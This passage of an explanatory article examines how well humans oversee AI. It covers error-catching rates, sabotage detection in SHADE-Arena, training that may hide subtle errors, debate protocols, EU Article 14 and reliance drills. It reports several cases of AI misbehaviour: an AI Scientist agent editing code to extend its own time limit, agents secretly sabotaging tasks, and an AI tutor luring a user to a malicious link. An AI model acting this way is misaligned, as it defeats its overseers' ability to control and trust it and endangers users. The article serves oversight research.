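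The unaided correction share on these items matters more for oversight. It was 19.3 per cent, compared with about 94 per cent for people who had two seconds to count an animal's legs. Participants could not correct most of the model's errors here, whether or not they saw its suggestions. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of its two suggestions 61 per cent of the time. Those who rejected both were right only 28.9 per cent of the time, so they usually gave a different wrong answer.

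Even the "unaided" figure may include some AI influence, because participants could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. They were also laypeople, and experts might have done much better on the science questions.

Three of the question sets are closer to overseeing an AI system, because people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one, SHADE-Arena, an agent carries out a routine job and may secretly sabotage it. The majority vote of the human raters was right on 42 per cent of the transcripts, and the model was right on 58 per cent. About two-thirds of the transcripts contained sabotage, so labelling every transcript suspicious would have been more accurate than either.

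People's answers differed from the model's on about 60 per cent of these transcripts, which means that people were right on roughly half of the model's errors. They tended to notice fraud familiar from everyday life, while the model detected routine steps that departed from the instructions. But an organisation couldn't have used the model's confidence to decide which answer to trust, because on the deception tasks that confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

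The same problem limited the gains on the benchmark as a whole. The model alone was right on 68.9 per cent of items, and sending selected items to people raised this to 69.3. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of items, so perfect selection would have raised accuracy to about 78 per cent.

### Does training hide the errors that remain?

All of these experiments treat the model's errors as fixed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training can change which errors remain, and leave the ones people are least likely to catch. They consider plans to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe. Some of that research requires judgements that people tend to get wrong, such as how well a laboratory test of honesty predicts a model's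 behaviour in use. If developers train an agent on reviewers' approval, they reward errors that reviewers miss as much as they reward correct work.

Whether this makes oversight less safe depends on how training affects the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. The table shows two possible effects of training.

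| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| Training removes the errors that reviewers caught | 8 | 18 | 9 | 17 |
| Training removes most of them but disguises 30 as subtle errors | 8 | 48 | 12 | 44 |

In the second row, the reviewers' hit rate falls from 74 to 35 per cent, but fewer errors get past them. A falling hit rate alone therefore doesn't show that oversight has become less safe. In the third row, the agent makes fewer errors than before training, but more get past the reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to worry about the third case but don't measure how often it happens.

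The argument also assumes that the people who check the work later have the same blind spots as the people whose approval shaped the training. Reviewers with more time, different expertise or better tools will find some of the subtle errors obvious. Longer viewing alone had this effect with the altered animals.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make different mistakes from people, which reviewers may miss because they don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Yet a person is more likely to know the right answer when the model's errors differ from their own. This difference can help a reviewer who redoes the task, but a reviewer who only reads through the work looking for the usual faults may miss the errors.

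Reviewers can also underestimate risk when they combine many results. Suppose ten studies each have a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and would miss the flaw if that assumption were false, a 5 per cent chance that it is false means at least a 5 per cent chance that they all miss the flaw. AI reviewers may not notice the shared assumption, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

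Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current models are fairly easy to catch, and that human researchers make systematic errors too. In most fields, later experiments expose such errors. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

### A debate that allows for human mistakes

Debate is one proposed way to oversee work that people can't check in full. Two AI systems argue about a claim and break it into smaller questions, and a human judge answers only a few. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions suit safety research, partly because some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgements.

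Dividing a task into subtasks can also leave out the original question. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide items into subtasks, some of which went to people. One item was a conversation in which an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided it into ten subtasks about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

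Systematic human error is especially dangerous in a debate. If people reliably misjudge one kind of question, a debater who defends a false claim can steer the argument towards it. One variant of debate tolerates some of these errors by letting the challenger overrule the judge. Call the debater who defends the claim Alice and the challenger Bob. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes, but the set has to be small:

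Pr(x is in Bob's set) ≤ ε

Here x is a question drawn from an agreed distribution, and ε is the largest share of errors the debate should tolerate. If both debaters reason perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that holds despite errors on any set of questions of that size. When the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of questions, Bob can choose exactly those questions and correct the answers, so the judge's errors can't make a false claim win.

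To rely on human oversight, someone has to know how often people are wrong, which requires correct answers to questions that people find hard to judge. A larger team with more time could recheck a sample of the judgments, but it would miss any mistakes it shares with the original judge.

The agreed distribution also causes difficulty when debates concentrate on rare questions. Suppose that people are wrong on 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, and ε is also 1 per cent. An odd kind of question makes up 0.5 per cent of normal questions, but trained debaters reach it in nearly every debate. Because this is less than ε, Bob can overrule the judge on all questions of that kind, and Alice may lose even when her claim is true. If the researchers instead measure ε on the questions that debates actually produce, Bob loses this advantage, but people's error rate on normal questions no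 longer shows how often they will be wrong, just as a model's error rate on familiar inputs doesn't show how often it will be wrong on out-of-distribution ones.

In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people were still wrong on about a quarter of the specialist questions after 20 minutes of research. A debate that tolerated an error rate of 1 per cent would have to reduce such questions to ones that people answer far more reliably.

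### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) quotes that phrase from the Act's 2021 draft.

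These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

The experiments support some of these requirements more than others. Awareness of over-reliance seems to achieve little by itself. The freelancers knew that the model made mistakes and still became more confident in its wrong answers, and the warnings that Vicente and Matute tested reduced the harm from bad advice but didn't remove it. The power to override a model is necessary, but the people judging used-car prices had that power and only about a third of their overrides were justified. The duty to help overseers understand a system's limits has better support, because descriptions of known failures have helped people tell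 where a model is reliable, although they can't help with failures that nobody has discovered.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could supply every control it lists to people who still miss most errors, although a regulator might reasonably object that such oversight isn't effective.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software, widen the gap between having a control and being able to use it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and argue that people can intervene in time only if they know enough about the agent, can observe what it does and can control it. A pause button, for example, is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh describe a research agent called the AI Scientist, whose experiments ran over a time limit.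 It tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who checked only the final result would not have seen this. They add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

### Reliance drills

An organisation can test its own overseers at work. Hunter and colleagues propose the reliance drill, in which an investigator secretly puts a mistake into an AI system's output and checks whether the user rejects it. They compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test whether staff recognise fraud.

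In the main example, doctors use an AI assistant to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand contains a deliberate medical error, and the software blocks the email if the doctor tries to send it. The doctor then learns of the mistake, and repeatedly missing such errors could lead to training. If many doctors miss them, the organisation might change the procedure or withdraw the assistant.

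Hunter and colleagues warn that the drills may make staff anxious, or lead them to reject good advice or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. If a mistake could do serious harm before anyone stopped it, as in the control of nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. They also outline a randomised trial with at least 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance.

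A failed drill doesn't show why the person failed. When a doctor misses an error in a draft, the investigator needs to know whether the doctor would have got the answer right without the draft. If not, the doctor needs medical training or more time. Drills measure only how often people catch bad drafts, so the organisation should also record how often they reject good ones.

Hunter and colleagues show that a language model instructed to mislead can give a wrong diagnosis with a plausible explanation. But, as in laboratory tests, using errors the model made without such an instruction would better show whether staff catch its systematic mistakes.

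Rare drills give only a rough estimate of an individual's hit rate. A doctor who handles 50 drafts on each of 240 working days would see about 12 drills a year. If the doctor caught six, the 95 per cent interval for the hit rate would run from about 25 to 75 per cent. An organisation with 100 such doctors would have about 1,200 results a year, enough to estimate the average hit rate and to compare hit rates for different kinds of error.

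### When imperfect oversight is worth having

Oversight can be useful even if the person and the model together are no more accurate than the better of the two. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. People can take over when a system fails, detect errors and decide whether to override them, or achieve better results with the system than either would alone. Most of the experiments with language models tested the third.

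An organisation that has measured its overseers' hit and false-alarm rates can work out whether checking is worthwhile. If 5 per cent of outputs were wrong, overseers with the *EduPanel* experts' rates (44 and 10 per cent) would catch 2.2 errors in every 100 outputs and raise 9.5 false alarms. Leaving aside the effort of reading the outputs, checking is worthwhile if the benefit of catching one error outweighs the trouble of dealing with about four false alarms. That may well be true for medical advice, and probably isn't for film recommendations. The same overseers would miss 2.8 errors in every 100 outputs, and the organisation's other safeguards would have to prevent the harm from those.

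Overseers have more chances to catch an error that the model repeats. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of catching each occurrence of a systematic error, independently of the others. They are nearly useless as a check on single outputs, but the chance that they catch at least one of 30 occurrences is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If the organisation investigates the error they caught and finds the pattern, it can have the model retrained to prevent later errors.

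Overseers can catch a systematic error through its repeated occurrences only if they can report what they notice and someone can tell the real discovery from the false alarms. Their chances of catching the error must also be largely independent. If every overseer has the same blind spot, 30 occurrences are no better than one. Drills that use the model's known errors won't reveal a blind spot that has kept an error from being found, so some of the checking should go to people with different training or to specialists who work without seeing the model's answer.
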